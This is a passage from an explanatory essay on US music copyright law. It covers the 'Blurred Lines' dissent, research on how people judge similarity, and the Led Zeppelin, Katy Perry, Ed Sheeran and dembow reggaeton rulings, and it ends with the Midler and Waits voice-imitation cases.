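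The songwriters argued that Gaye's composition, like Satava's glass jellyfish, deserved only thin protection, so that only a virtually identical song would infringe. The majority held that Gaye's protection was broad because music offers a wide range of expression. Nguyen called this a false comparison because it set music in general against one particular sculpture. Her objection is sound, since sculptors also have countless forms to choose from. Satava's protection was thin because so little of his own expression remained once the court had removed the stock elements, and the majority never analyzed Gaye's song in that way.

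The majority wrote that its decision "does not grant license to copyright a musical style or 'groove'". Nguyen wrote in dissent that the decision let the heirs "accomplish what no one has before: copyright a musical style".

### Ten notes and twelve

Nguyen compared the songs as written, element by element, to show that they shared only a style. Her longest comparison concerns the signature phrase, which has ten notes in Gaye's song and twelve in "Blurred Lines" and lasts less than four seconds. Finell had found four similarities between the two versions of the phrase.

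| Likeness | "Got to Give It Up" | "Blurred Lines" | Nguyen's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated notes at the start | One note, four times | A note twice, a different note, then the first again | "Happy Birthday" and Beethoven's Fifth Symphony also start with repeated notes |
| Shared pitches | Three rising in a row, later two falling | The same five | Runs this short recur in many songs |
| Opening rhythm | Six eighth notes | Six eighth notes | A plain pattern lasting about 1.5 seconds |
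| Last syllable | Spread over three notes | Spread over two | A common vocal technique |

Finell considered pitch the most important likeness. Nguyen pointed out that the twelve notes of the Western scale allow only 1,728 three-note sequences (12 × 12 × 12), many of them unlikely to appear in a pop song. If the first person to use each sequence owned it, songwriters would soon run out. Nguyen also cited Finell's testimony that the odd note near the start of the phrase in "Blurred Lines" broke a rule and stood out, which meant that the most noticeable of the first four notes was one that Gaye did not write.

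Nguyen then considered the phrase as a whole, since a combination of unprotected elements can sometimes be protected. The two versions begin and end on different pitches. The five shared pitches fall at different points in the bar, so a singer stresses them differently, and only two have similar chords beneath them. The highest and longest note clashes with the harmony in Gaye's song but fits it in "Blurred Lines". Gaye's phrase is the first thing he sings, while Thicke sings his after several lines of verse. Kronstadt himself had observed that no two notes matched in pitch, rhythm and placement.

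She dealt with the other similarities more briefly. Theme X on the deposit copy has the same pitches and rhythm as the start of "Happy Birthday", but shares no pitches with the corresponding phrase of "Blurred Lines". The written bass line anticipates the beat, while the one in "Blurred Lines" lands on it. Gaye's song has no chorus, but "Blurred Lines" has a conventional one.

Her analysis has weak points. To show that Gaye's hook was commonplace, she cited the title song of the musical *Dreamgirls*, which dates from 1981, four years after Gaye's hit. A later song suggests that two writers can arrive at the same four notes independently, but not that the notes were already in common use when Gaye wrote his song. She also wrote that "Blurred Lines" and Gaye's song have no chords in common. The chords do have different names, but Gaye's A7 is the A chord in "Blurred Lines" with one note added,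 as she acknowledged elsewhere.

The majority objected that Nguyen was acting as both expert and juror, and that trial judges cannot be expected to know enough musicology to do what she had done. It did not respond to her musical analysis in detail. Nguyen pointed out that judges often compare books, films and pictures themselves and dismiss weak claims, as they did with the two dolphin drawings. Judges who cannot read music can appoint a neutral expert.

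The majority is right that its rule would not let a later plaintiff claim copyright in a groove. But neither the majority nor the jury identified any protected expression that Thicke and Williams had taken. The verdict form recorded only the jury's conclusions, so other musicians could not learn from the case what they had to avoid. On the sheet music alone, Nguyen seems right that the songs share too little for infringement. The jurors may have relied on a combination of small similarities, which the law allows, or only on the songs' similar feel.

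### The inverse ratio rule in March and July

The appeal court published its decision twice. In the first version, filed on 21 March 2018, Smith relied on the inverse ratio rule, under which stronger proof of access reduces how much similarity a plaintiff has to show. Williams and Thicke had admitted knowing Gaye's song, so he wrote that the heirs' burden was "lowered accordingly". He added that the heirs still had to show some substantial similarity and that precedent required him to apply the rule.

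Nguyen objected that the rule confuses whether someone copied with whether he took too much. Columbia's art director, for example, had Steinberg's cover on his office wall, which makes even small likenesses in Columbia's poster good evidence that his artist worked from the cover. But its presence on the wall does not make the poster any more similar to it. A sliding scale is therefore reasonable for deciding whether copying took place, but not whether the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe. In the "Blurred Lines" case, hardly anyone doubted that the songwriters had Gaye in mind, and Nguyen herself saw plenty of evidence that they were trying to evoke his style.

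On 11 July 2018 the court refused to rehear the case and replaced its March opinion with an amended one, which is the version that stands. The new version omitted the statement of the inverse ratio rule, its application to the heirs' burden, and Nguyen's criticism of the rule. The majority also changed its defence of an instruction that had allowed jurors to consider access "in connection with" substantial similarity. It had first justified the instruction by the inverse ratio rule, but now wrote that the instruction merely reflected the heirs' right to prove copying by indirect evidence.

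The amended opinion left the result and the awards unchanged. It does not reject the inverse ratio rule, which the Ninth Circuit abandoned only in 2020, in a case about Led Zeppelin. At the trial three years before the amendment, the jurors had been free to consider the songwriters' admitted knowledge of Gaye's song when they judged how similar the songs were. The verdict form does not show whether they did.

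### How people judge similarity

In 2011 the law professor Jamie Lund published an experiment on the "lay listener" test, in which jurors decide by ear whether two songs are too similar. She took two pairs of songs from real lawsuits, one of them over Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You", and had a computer play the disputed melodies with different tempos, keys and instruments. Her participants read instructions adapted from those given to real juries. *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lund's participants judged the same pair of melodies very differently depending on how it was performed. A reviewer for the legal website Jotwell took Lund's study as a sign that trust in juries may be misplaced.

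That conclusion rests on only two pairs of songs, but it points to a problem with Kronstadt's ban on the commercial recording. Nobody can hear sheet music until someone plays it, which requires choosing a tempo and instruments. Each side in the "Blurred Lines" trial made its own choices, and if Lund is right, those choices could have affected the verdict even though neither side changed the melody.

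What jurors know about the defendant may also affect how similar two works seem to them. Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) tested this with pictures in *Judging Similarity*. They asked 152 people to rate the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7, based only on the works themselves. They told one group that the second artist had copied the first, and the other group that the second artist had not known the earlier work. The average rating was 4.61 in the first group and 4.28 in the second. Only two pairs, both of rugs, showed a clear difference on their own, and without them the overall result was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

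In a second experiment, all participants knew that one photograph was a copy of another and that a finding of similarity could make the copier liable. Of 352 participants, some read that the original photographer had spent two months preparing the shot, and others that it had taken ten minutes. On a ten-point scale, the two-month group rated the pictures' similarity at 7.21 on average, and the ten-minute group at 6.71. Ratings of 9 or 10, meaning nearly identical, came from 28.7% of the two-month group and 20.1% of the ten-minute group. Another 141 people read either that the copy had cut sales of the original by more than 60% or that it had made no difference, and this had no effect on their ratings. The researchers added participants to the comparison of effort after seeing early results, which makes a chance finding more likely. Still, an effect of effort on similarity ratings would be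 a problem for copyright law, which gives no extra protection for hard work.

These are small shifts among people who spent a few minutes on an online survey. Jurors deliberate together and hear far more evidence, which might dilute the effect of any single fact or give them more reasons to favour one side. The "Blurred Lines" jurors heard both songwriters acknowledge that Gaye had inspired them. If the first experiment carries over to music, hearing this made the songs sound more alike to the jurors. In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Lee and Moshirnia doubt more generally that anyone deciding a copyright case is in the position of the ordinary audience whose response matters under the law.

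Yuan and colleagues compared listeners' judgments with court decisions. They collected 40 music cases decided between 1915 and 2018 in seven jurisdictions. Plaintiffs had won 18 of them. Of the 51 participants, 28 heard excerpts from the full recordings. The other 23 heard only the melodies, played on a computer piano, and separately read the lyrics. Everyone rated how similar the two works in each case were and said whether the later one infringed. Their answers on infringement matched the courts' decisions 57.9% of the time for full recordings, 57.5% for melodies and 51.5% for lyrics. Someone who answered "no infringement" every time would have matched 55% of the decisions.

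The similarity ratings were more informative. The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair and chose the cutoff that worked best. With ratings of the full recordings, this method matched up to 83% of the court decisions. A program that put both melodies in the same key, ignored rhythm and counted matching notes got 75%. Both figures are inflated because the researchers chose the cutoffs using the same 40 cases. They had expected people to do best when they heard only the melody, which courts have traditionally treated as the most important part of a composition.

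These results do not establish that jurors should always hear the record. In several of the 40 cases, the judge or jury had listened to the commercial recordings, so the participants may have agreed with them partly because they heard the same sounds. Agreement with a court's decision also does not prove that the decision was right. The sample leaves out most of the easy cases, which people settle or drop, and 48 of the 51 participants were native speakers of Chinese, though most of the songs were in English.

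Two of the cases show how much similarity in feel can differ from similarity in melody. A judge had found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" subconsciously copied "He's So Fine". More than half of the notes match, yet participants who heard the recordings rated their similarity below 2 out of 5 on average. In the "Blurred Lines" case, the two songs' signature phrases match in about 45% of their notes. Two random melodies from the same scales would match that closely about one time in five. The full recordings seemed somewhat more alike than that, but not strikingly so. A jury that goes by overall impression could therefore overlook a copied melody if the arrangement is new, or find infringement where only the arrangement is familiar.

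Jurors may hear even more of a song's feel in cases about newer music. The majority noted that the deposit-copy dispute will arise less often over time, because current law protects works fixed in sound recordings. When a recording defines the composition, jurors can also hear sounds such as cowbell and party noises, and they will need instructions about which ones to disregard.

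## Led Zeppelin, Ed Sheeran and the dembow rhythm: common musical elements

Between 2020 and 2026, American courts rejected a series of claims to scales, chords and beats. The "Blurred Lines" jurors never had to identify which shared material belonged to Marvin Gaye, but judges in the later cases pressed plaintiffs to say exactly what they owned. The plaintiffs usually pointed to something musicians had long used.

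### "Stairway to Heaven" and one page of sheet music

Randy Wolfe, the guitarist of the band Spirit, wrote an instrumental called "Taurus" in 1966 or 1967. His publisher registered it by sending the Copyright Office a single page of sheet music. Led Zeppelin released "Stairway to Heaven" in late 1971. Wolfe died in 1997 without suing, but in 2014 Michael Skidmore, a trustee of his estate, sued, claiming that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" copied "Taurus". The two bands had played at the same venue at least three times, and Led Zeppelin had covered another Spirit song. Jimmy Page, Led Zeppelin's guitarist, testified that he owned the album with "Taurus" on it but did not know the tune. In 2016 a jury found that Page and the singer Robert Plant had had access to "Taurus", but that the original elements of "Taurus" were not similar to "Stairway to Heaven".

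Both openings have a line that descends in semitones, the smallest steps on a piano, while the guitar plays chords one note at a time. Skidmore's musicologist, Alexander Stewart, found five kinds of similarity:

1. the descending line, which skips the note E before it returns to A, and its chords
2. the lengths of the notes in that line
3. a melody of broken chords and pairs of notes, including A–B, B–C and C–F♯
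4. a steady rhythm of eighth notes
5. the "pitch collection", meaning that certain notes occur in the same proportions

Led Zeppelin's musicologist, Lawrence Ferrara, answered that matching pairs of notes made the melodies no more alike than "crab" and "absent", which both contain "ab". He said that using notes in the same proportions meant as little as "senator" and "treason" using the same letters.

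In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict after a three-judge panel had ordered a new trial. All eleven judges agreed to abolish the inverse ratio rule, which had tied the required similarity to the proof of access. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote that access "in no way can prove substantial similarity" and that the rule had no basis in the Copyright Act. She also found it illogical, since it implied that someone who knew a song well could infringe it without taking anything from it. The rule also favoured the owners of popular works, because almost anyone can now find those works online.

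McKeown also wrote that a combination of common elements qualifies for protection only if the elements are numerous and their arrangement is original, as the glass jellyfish case required, and they form a "coherent pattern, synthesis, or design". She thought Stewart had listed five separate categories without showing how they worked together. If such a list were enough, very different songs, novels and paintings would count as similar because they shared some notes, words or colours.

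Judge Sandra Ikuta, joined by one colleague, dissented on this part. The trial judge had told the jurors that copyright does not protect scales, broken chords or three-note sequences, but did not tell them that it might protect a combination of these. Ikuta thought this omission "cut the heart out of Skidmore's case". The features all occurred within four bars, many of them at the same time, so she did not see how the majority could call them scattered. She also mentioned William Carlos Williams's poem "The Red Wheelbarrow", which is memorable although it consists of sixteen ordinary words. The majority replied that Skidmore's lawyers had neither objected to the missing instruction nor argued the theory at trial.

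Ikuta's description of the music is more convincing, since a bass line and the melody above it are not put together at random. But Judge Paul Watford, writing only for himself, gave a reason for the same result that did not depend on what the lawyers had said. There are few ways to combine five basic elements in four bars, so he would have given the passage only thin protection. The melodies had different notes, so "Stairway to Heaven" was not close enough to infringe. Watford also read the statement in the "Blurred Lines" appeal that music deserves broad protection as applying only to whole songs.

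### Katy Perry's eight notes

A week after the Led Zeppelin decision, a trial judge in California threw out a $2.8 million verdict against Katy Perry and her co-defendants. A jury had found in 2019 that her song "Dark Horse" infringed "Joyful Noise", a Christian hip-hop song from 2008, and awarded its creators 22.5% of the net profits. The dispute was over an ostinato, a short, repeating instrumental figure. Chike Ojukwu had recorded the one in "Joyful Noise" on a free music website in 2007 and later sold it to the rapper Marcus Gray.

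If the notes of the minor scale are numbered from 1 to 7, the two figures look like this:

| Position in the figure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark Horse" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| "Joyful Noise", first time | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Joyful Noise", second time | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Every note lasts equally long, apart from some slides between notes in "Joyful Noise". The first six notes match.

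Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion upholding the "Blurred Lines" verdict, also wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Gray v. Hudson* (2022), which rejected the verdict against Perry. This time the defendants' lawyers had moved for judgment as a matter of law, so the appeal judges could review the strength of the evidence.

The plaintiffs' musicologist, Todd Decker, had found five or six similarities but conceded that no single one would have been enough. Smith wrote that nobody can own the minor scale and that eight notes in an even rhythm are a trite choice. He considered the shared texture too abstract to protect, since it was only a sparse sound in which the ostinato begins almost alone. Decker had also described the timbre, or tone quality, of both synthesizers as high, artificial and "pingy". Smith answered that the copyright in a composition does not cover the sound of the instrument,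 whether a synthesizer or a trombone. He also found that the figures follow conventions of popular music in building tension on the third note of the scale and releasing it on the second.

That left the pitches, which Smith distinguished from a melody because a melody also has rhythm. Copyright may protect an eight-note melody, but not its eight pitches without the rhythm. He then considered the shared pitches together with the flat rhythm, and described the result as a "two-note snippet of a descending minor scale" with some notes repeated.

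This description is not enough on its own. Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" moves almost entirely up and down a scale, and a judge could make it sound equally trivial. The evidence from older songs gave Smith better support. Ferrara, who also testified for Perry, showed that "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" has the same six-note sequence, though in the major scale, and that "Merrily We Roll Along" has a similar one. Musicologists also searched databases of melodies and found the sequence in thousands of earlier works, according to GW Law, though Smith did not need their research.

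### Four chords and an early change

The claim that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" copied "Let's Get It On" rested on two elements. Ed Townsend and Marvin Gaye wrote "Let's Get It On" in 1973, and Sheeran and Amy Wadge wrote "Thinking Out Loud" in 2014. Townsend's heirs sued first, and a jury cleared Sheeran in May 2023. Structured Asset Sales, a firm that buys song royalties and sells investors securities based on them, owned a ninth of the royalties from "Let's Get It On" and had sued separately. Twelve days after the verdict, Judge Louis Stanton, who had decided for Saul Steinberg 36 years earlier, ruled against the firm without a trial.

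The chords in the deposit copy of "Let's Get It On" are E♭, G minor, A♭ and B♭7. They are built on the first, third, fourth and fifth notes of the E♭ major scale, and musicians write the progression as I–iii–IV–V so that it applies in any key. Three of the four are the basic chords I, IV and V. The firm itself described Sheeran's progression as I–I–IV–V. In the same key, that progression stays on E♭ where Gaye's song moves to G minor.

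The other element was the timing of the chord changes. In "Let's Get It On", the second and fourth changes come slightly before the beat on which a listener would expect them. Musicians call this anticipation, a form of syncopation, which is the placing of accents off the expected beat. The firm accepted that nobody could own the chord progression by itself, and claimed only the combination of the progression and its timing.

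In the Second Circuit's *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (2024), Judge Park held that the combination of chord progression and syncopated harmonic rhythm was too common to protect. Ferrara, by now an expert for Sheeran, had found it in two earlier songs, "Georgy Girl" and "Since I Lost My Baby". The firm's musicologist, John Covach, replied only that the best-known recordings of those songs did not contain it. Park considered this irrelevant, since Ferrara was not suggesting that Gaye and Townsend had taken the combination from those recordings. Park also feared that protecting something so basic would give its owner a monopoly over material that pop songwriters use constantly. Taken as a whole, "Thinking Out Loud" and "Let's Get It On" had quite different melodies and lyrics.

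Two earlier songs are weak evidence that a combination is commonplace, and they do not prove that Townsend copied. They do suggest that a songwriter could arrive at the combination by routine rather than by a creative choice. Covach called it "unmistakable" but gave no evidence that it was unusual, so Park had little to weigh against Ferrara's examples.

Park declined to adopt Stanton's simpler reason, that two elements are not "numerous", because he did not think originality could be reduced to counting. A numerical rule would be easy for songwriters to follow but would make little musical sense, since someone might combine two elements in a surprising way or ten in a predictable one. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to revive the suit in June 2025, as Music Business Worldwide's *Bad Bunny wins crucial reggaeton ‘dembow’ rhythm ruling* reports.

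By then a court had applied the Sheeran decision to Dua Lipa's 2020 hit "Levitating". The owners of two older songs, including the 1979 disco track "Wiggle and Giggle All Night", had sued her. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Larball Publishing Company, Inc. v. Dua Lipa*, the judge found in 2025 that the claim amounted to a descending scale and one more matching note. The plaintiffs had also pointed to a fast tempo and a "patter style" of singing, but she considered these too common to protect, alone or together. She cited the Sheeran decision for the statement that two unprotected elements are "not sufficiently numerous or original" to qualify for protection. Lipa would have won without that statement, but in the Sheeran decision it is Park's summary of what Sheeran's lawyers had argued, and Park expressly avoided a test based on numbers.

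### "Fish Market" and nearly 2,000 songs

The reggaeton lawsuit concerns a beat used throughout the genre. In 1989 two Jamaican producers, Cleveland "Clevie" Browne and Wycliffe "Steely" Johnson, made an instrumental called "Fish Market". Other musicians recorded several versions of it, including "Dem Bow", which gave the rhythm its name, and "Pounder (Dub Mix II)". In 2021 Browne and Johnson's heirs began suing reggaeton artists and their companies. Their claim grew to cover nearly 2,000 tracks, including "Despacito", by more than 150 artists, such as Bad Bunny and Drake. *Billboard* estimated the potential damages at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Music Business Worldwide.

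Loeb & Loeb's *Browne v. Donalds* sets out the pattern that the plaintiffs claimed:

- a programmed kick drum, snare and hi-hat playing a one-bar pattern
- a tambourine playing throughout the bar
- a synthesized tom-tom on beats one and three
- timbales that improvise and play a roll at the end of every second bar
- a synthesized bass playing B♭ on beats one and three

Armand's *Copyrighting a Genre?* traces the rhythm to the nineteenth-century habanera, which also appears in Cuban contradanza, Argentine tango and Puerto Rican bomba. That history makes it difficult to claim copyright in the underlying rhythm, but it does not show that anyone before 1989 had arranged it for these seven instruments in this way.

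The trial judge, André Birotte Jr., refused to dismiss the case in May 2024. He had arranged to decide whether copyright protected the beat before the parties argued over which songs infringed it. Each side asked him to rule on protection in its favour, and on 1 July 2026 he denied both requests. The experts disagreed about which elements the tracks contained, how those elements worked and whether they were commonplace, and he held that a jury should choose between the experts.

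Two weeks later, Bad Bunny and his label asked Birotte to reconsider. They argued that he had overlooked a more basic problem, which was that no single work the plaintiffs owned contained the claimed combination. On 1 September he agreed and reversed his decision in *Cleveland Constantine Browne et al v. Rodney Sebastian Clark et al* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2026).

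The plaintiffs owned the composition and recording of "Fish Market", the composition of "Dem Bow" and only the recording of "Pounder". Their complaint included a two-bar transcription of the beat, which they had repeatedly explained by referring to all three tracks. Judge Birotte found that the record did not show that any one track contained the complete pattern. He wrote that collecting elements from several works and calling the result a copyrighted work was an attempt to create that work "through the litigation itself". A jury could decide whether an arrangement was original, but the judge first had to know which work contained it.

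At a hearing in August, the plaintiffs had said more definitely than before that "Fish Market" contained the whole two-bar pattern. They said they had mentioned the other tracks only because those contained much of the same arrangement. Birotte was unpersuaded. The clarification came after the defendants had asked for it for years, and it was hard to reconcile with earlier testimony. He added that plaintiffs also may not take elements out of a single work and rearrange them into a new combination.

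The principle is sound because a defendant cannot answer a claim whose subject keeps changing, and a court cannot compare a song with a combination that nobody ever recorded. A court had the same concern when it made an artist suing Starbucks name a particular picture. Birotte's ruling also weighs against Sobel's idea that a protectable style can extend over several works, since a genre's beat is what its many tracks have in common.

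How Birotte applied the principle is easier to dispute. A judge who decides a case without a trial is supposed to resolve reasonable doubts in favour of the losing side. Whether seven instruments play a certain pattern in "Fish Market" looks like a factual question that jurors could help answer by listening. Birotte avoided that question by treating the plaintiffs' failure to name a work consistently as a legal defect. He relied heavily on the Led Zeppelin decision, but Skidmore had taken all his elements from one page of one composition, so Birotte extended that decision to a different problem.

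The forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026) welcomed the order in *Baby step in the right direction for the Reggaeton Case*. He argues that nobody "selected" seven elements in Kingston in 1989 and that the plaintiffs selected them much later, for the lawsuit. This slightly overstates the point, because a producer who programs a drum pattern chooses its sounds, even if he doesn't think of them as a list. McBrearty is more convincing when he says that the transcription elaborates the beat into something different from what anyone made. He also wants the plaintiffs to name the single worst example of "Fish Market" inside another record, which he says nobody has done since he began asking in 2023.

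In the reggaeton lawsuit over the dembow rhythm, Judge Birotte expressly did not decide whether the rhythmic elements were original, separately or together. He also left open the claims that artists had copied the plaintiffs' sound recordings. *Bad Bunny Scores Huge Win as Judge Reverses Ruling in Historic Reggaeton Lawsuit* (Giacomazzo, 2026) therefore overstated the order when it reported that the producers cannot claim copyright in the dembow rhythm.

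In early December 2026, Birotte denied the plaintiffs' request to change the September ruling, leaving only claims of direct sampling, or using a piece of the actual recording (Costa, 2026, *Judge Denies Reconsideration in Reggaeton Dembow Copyright Case*). Metro Puerto Rico's *Bad Bunny y Daddy Yankee logran otra victoria judicial en defensa del reguetón* (2026) also reported the decision. For now, artists who sampled "Fish Market" are still at risk, but those who programmed a similar beat from scratch are not.

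### Music made by ear

One objection to these decisions is that they favor musicians who write their music down over those who work by ear. The deposit-copy rule is the clearest example. Skidmore complained that it disadvantaged people who could not read music, since an accurate transcription took time and money. McKeown answered that Wolfe's publisher had gotten "Taurus" transcribed, that digital tools now make transcription easier, and that the Copyright Office has accepted recordings for decades.

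Her answer does little to help the musicians the rule affects, because the software did not exist in 1967, when the Copyright Office also refused to accept recordings as deposits for compositions. A better defence of the rule is that the deposit was meant to let other musicians find out what somebody claimed to own. They could no longer learn this from the page if the estate could add features from a record. But few songwriters are likely to have travelled to Washington to inspect a manuscript, whereas many had heard the record.

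Covach faced the same rule when he tried to introduce a bass line in the Sheeran case. The deposit copy had none, but he inferred one from the lowest notes of the written chords, and it matched the bass on Gaye's recording. Stanton excluded it because nobody had written it down. Park added that if the bass line was as obvious as Covach claimed, it contributed no creativity anyway. The reasoning holds for that bass line, which just follows the chords. But it makes improvised parts hard for a songwriter to protect, because they are missing from the deposit copy and any that an expert could infer from it are probably too ordinary to matter.

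"Fish Market" is too recent for the deposit-copy rule to apply, but notation was still central to the dispute because the plaintiffs tried to capture the beat in two written bars. Birotte let Browne and the mixing engineer Lynford Marshall testify about how they had made the track, but not give expert opinions on its originality or on the absence of earlier examples. That limit is reasonable, since a producer can make a beat without surveying every earlier one, but it means that producers need to hire someone else to describe their work in terms a court will accept.

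A deeper complaint is that courts rank melody and lyrics above rhythm. Park quoted a 1952 decision that calls originality of rhythm "a rarity, if not an impossibility". Simple arithmetic suggests this is too sweeping. If a bar has eight equal slots and a drum can sound or stay silent in each, one drum has 256 possible patterns (2⁸), while a kick, snare and hi-hat together have almost 17 million (2²⁴). By comparison, there are about 5.8 million possible eight-note tunes in an even rhythm on a seven-note scale (7⁸). Most of the drum patterns would be no good for dancing and most of the tunes would be unpleasant, so the totals are a poor measure of how many choices a musician really has. But they show that a beat for several instruments need not offer less choice than a short melody.

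Neither the composition copyright nor the recording copyright protects a sound's timbre from imitation. Smith excluded the sound of Gray's synthesizer from the composition copyright because timbre belongs to a performance or recording. The recording copyright does not cover imitations. A producer whose main contribution is a new drum sound or texture can therefore stop people from sampling it, but not from recreating it.

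Defenders of these rulings can reply that claims also failed when the material was easy to write down, as with the descending line in "Taurus", the pitches of "Joyful Noise" and the chords of "Let's Get It On". The judges objected that the material was basic and widely shared. Stronger rights in rhythm would also most restrict other musicians who work by ear. If the claim to the dembow beat had succeeded in full, thousands of reggaeton tracks might have needed a licence from the owners of the 1989 instrumental "Fish Market", and so might the next producer to build on the beat.

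That is a good argument against protecting a genre's basic pulse, but it doesn't justify treating every rhythm as unprotectable. A court could judge a beat as it judges a melody, by identifying the recording that contains it and asking whether the pattern was already routine when its author made it. For "Fish Market", the relevant evidence would be recordings from before 1989, and the thousands of later tracks that used the beat should not count against it.

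## Bette Midler and Tom Waits: imitating a singer's voice

Bette Midler and Tom Waits both won money from advertisers who had hired people to sound like them. Neither sued for copyright infringement. A singer who copies another singer's voice does not infringe the copyright in that singer's recordings, just as a producer who recreates a synthesizer's tone from scratch does not infringe the copyright in the record that inspired it. Midler and Waits relied on the right of publicity, which comes mostly from US state law and lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. Waits also used the federal law against false endorsement.

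### The sound-alike rule

Congress extended copyright to sound recordings in 1971 but limited it from the start, as the University of Oregon textbook chapter *Sound Recordings* explains. Under what is now section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a recording can stop others from duplicating, remixing or altering its actual sounds. The owner has no claim against a new recording that imitates the original, however closely, if its makers produced all the sounds themselves.

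The outcome therefore depends on how someone made the new recording, as a federal court noted of an earlier version of the rule in a 1974 *Memorandum Opinion re Jury Instructions*. Suppose a record contains a long scream. A producer who takes the scream from the record and slows it down has altered the recorded sounds, which only the copyright owner may do. A singer who imitates the scream has made new sounds, even if nobody can tell the two apart.

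### A licensed song and a hired voice

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made nineteen television commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury, using popular songs of the 1970s to remind young professionals of their college days. The agency wanted the original singers but could not get them for ten of the commercials, so it hired sound-alikes. Bette Midler's manager refused as soon as he heard the call was about a commercial. The agency then found Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. It played her Midler's record of "Do You Want to Dance" and told her to imitate it as closely as possible, leaving out a few "aahs". Several people who heard the commercial thought Midler was singing.

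Bobby Freeman, who wrote the song and first recorded it in 1958, had given the agency permission to use it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Section 114(b) allowed Hedwig to imitate the record. The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief", but he knew of no law against it and ruled for them.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling. Judge Noonan (1988), in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, rejected several grounds before accepting one. Midler could not have claimed the song itself. Nancy Sinatra had lost such a claim in 1970, after the same agency used a licensed "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" to advertise tyres. Midler did not compete with Ford, since she made no commercials. A California statute on the commercial use of a person's voice did not apply, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's.

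Noonan relied instead on judge-made California law, especially a 1974 case about a racing driver, Lothar Motschenbacher. A cigarette commercial had shown his car with a different number. Viewers could not make out his face, but some recognised the car's markings and concluded that he was endorsing the brand. Noonan thought a voice was even more personal than a car's decorations, and wrote, "To impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity." The agency had shown that the voice was worth something by asking Midler first and then going to some trouble to find a substitute.

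Noonan's narrow rule makes a seller liable if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He declined to hold that every vocal imitation in an advertisement is unlawful, and he noted that the First Amendment protects uses of a person's identity that inform or have cultural value. In October 1989 a jury awarded Midler $400,000. She had sought $2.5 million from the agency and $10 million from Ford, but the courts had ruled out punitive damages.

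### Corn chips and "Step Right Up"

Three months after the Midler decision, another agency, Tracy-Locke, was preparing a radio commercial for a new flavour of Doritos. The agency was inspired by Tom Waits's "Step Right Up", a 1976 parody of sales talk, but had written a new jingle with similar rhyming patter. Waits has a raspy voice and had said publicly that musicians should not do commercials. The agency's producer knew this because Waits had once very quickly turned down his offer of a Diet Coke commercial.

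The agency first tried a singer with a deep, bluesy voice, but neither its executives nor those of Frito-Lay, which makes Doritos, liked the result. They settled on Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had performed Waits's songs for more than ten years and had perfected an imitation of him. At the recording session, the producer grew worried and asked Carter to tone down the imitation. The producer also recorded a version with another singer. Frito-Lay chose Carter's version after the agency promised to cover the cost of any lawsuit. More than 250 radio stations broadcast it, and Waits heard it while a guest on a Los Angeles programme.

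Waits won on both of his claims in 1990. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (1992), Judge Boochever of the Ninth Circuit upheld nearly all of the jury's award:

| Reason for the award | Jury | After appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of Waits's services | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Injury to his peace, happiness and feelings | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Harm to his goodwill and future publicity value | $75,000 | $75,000 |
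| Punishment of Tracy-Locke | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Punishment of Frito-Lay | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| False endorsement | $100,000 | none |

Boochever removed the last sum because it paid Waits a second time for the same services, and Waits did not object. He kept an award of lawyers' fees. Much of the remaining damages reflects Waits's stand against advertising. Waits testified that he spent days phoning friends to say he wasn't the singer, and Boochever thought the commercial had made Waits look like a hypocrite. Punitive damages were available this time because the agency knew about Midler's case and went ahead anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Tom Waits Wins $2 1/2 Million in Voice-Theft Suit* reported that lawyers on both sides called the award the first of its kind to a popular singer over an advertising mimic.

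The false endorsement claim came under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids misleading consumers about whether a person approves of a product. Frito-Lay objected that Waits was not a competitor, since he did not sell snacks. Boochever answered that people whose endorsements are faked rarely compete with the advertiser, and that Waits had a commercial interest in his identity. He also rejected the argument that Waits was too obscure, reasoning that a singer's voice can be widely known even if the singer is not a superstar, and that lesser fame means lower damages.

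### Where a voice ends and a style begins

The defendants admitted copying Waits's style but denied copying his voice. They asked the trial judge to tell the jurors that style includes mood, phrasing and timing, and that no singer can own it. The distinction had already misled the agency. It had told its lawyer only that the music had the same "feeling", without mentioning the voice, and he had advised in a ten-minute phone call that Waits would have no case because a singer's style is free to copy.

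The judge refused to give the instruction, and Boochever found no error. The jurors had been told that they could find voice misappropriation only if people familiar with Waits believed he was performing, not if the commercial merely reminded them of him. This is a sensible way to separate voice from style, because many singers can share a style, while listeners will take a convincing imitation of a voice for a particular singer. But Boochever declined to decide whether the law requires listeners to be fooled, so other courts need not apply this test.

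In practice, a singer's voice and style are hard to separate. The defendants' experts testified that people recognise a voice more easily when the style is similar too. Carter's growl probably convinced more listeners because he used it for the kind of comic sales patter that Waits had recorded. A voice is also partly a set of habits. In 1962 another court let the comedian Bert Lahr sue over a cartoon duck that imitated his "style of vocal delivery", which he claimed was distinctive and included his pitch, accent and inflection. Journalists also blurred the distinction. The Los Angeles Times' *People Watch* reported that Midler had an exclusive right to her "vocal style", and Adweek's *T-L/DDB Case May Impact National Ads* reported that California had laws protecting style.

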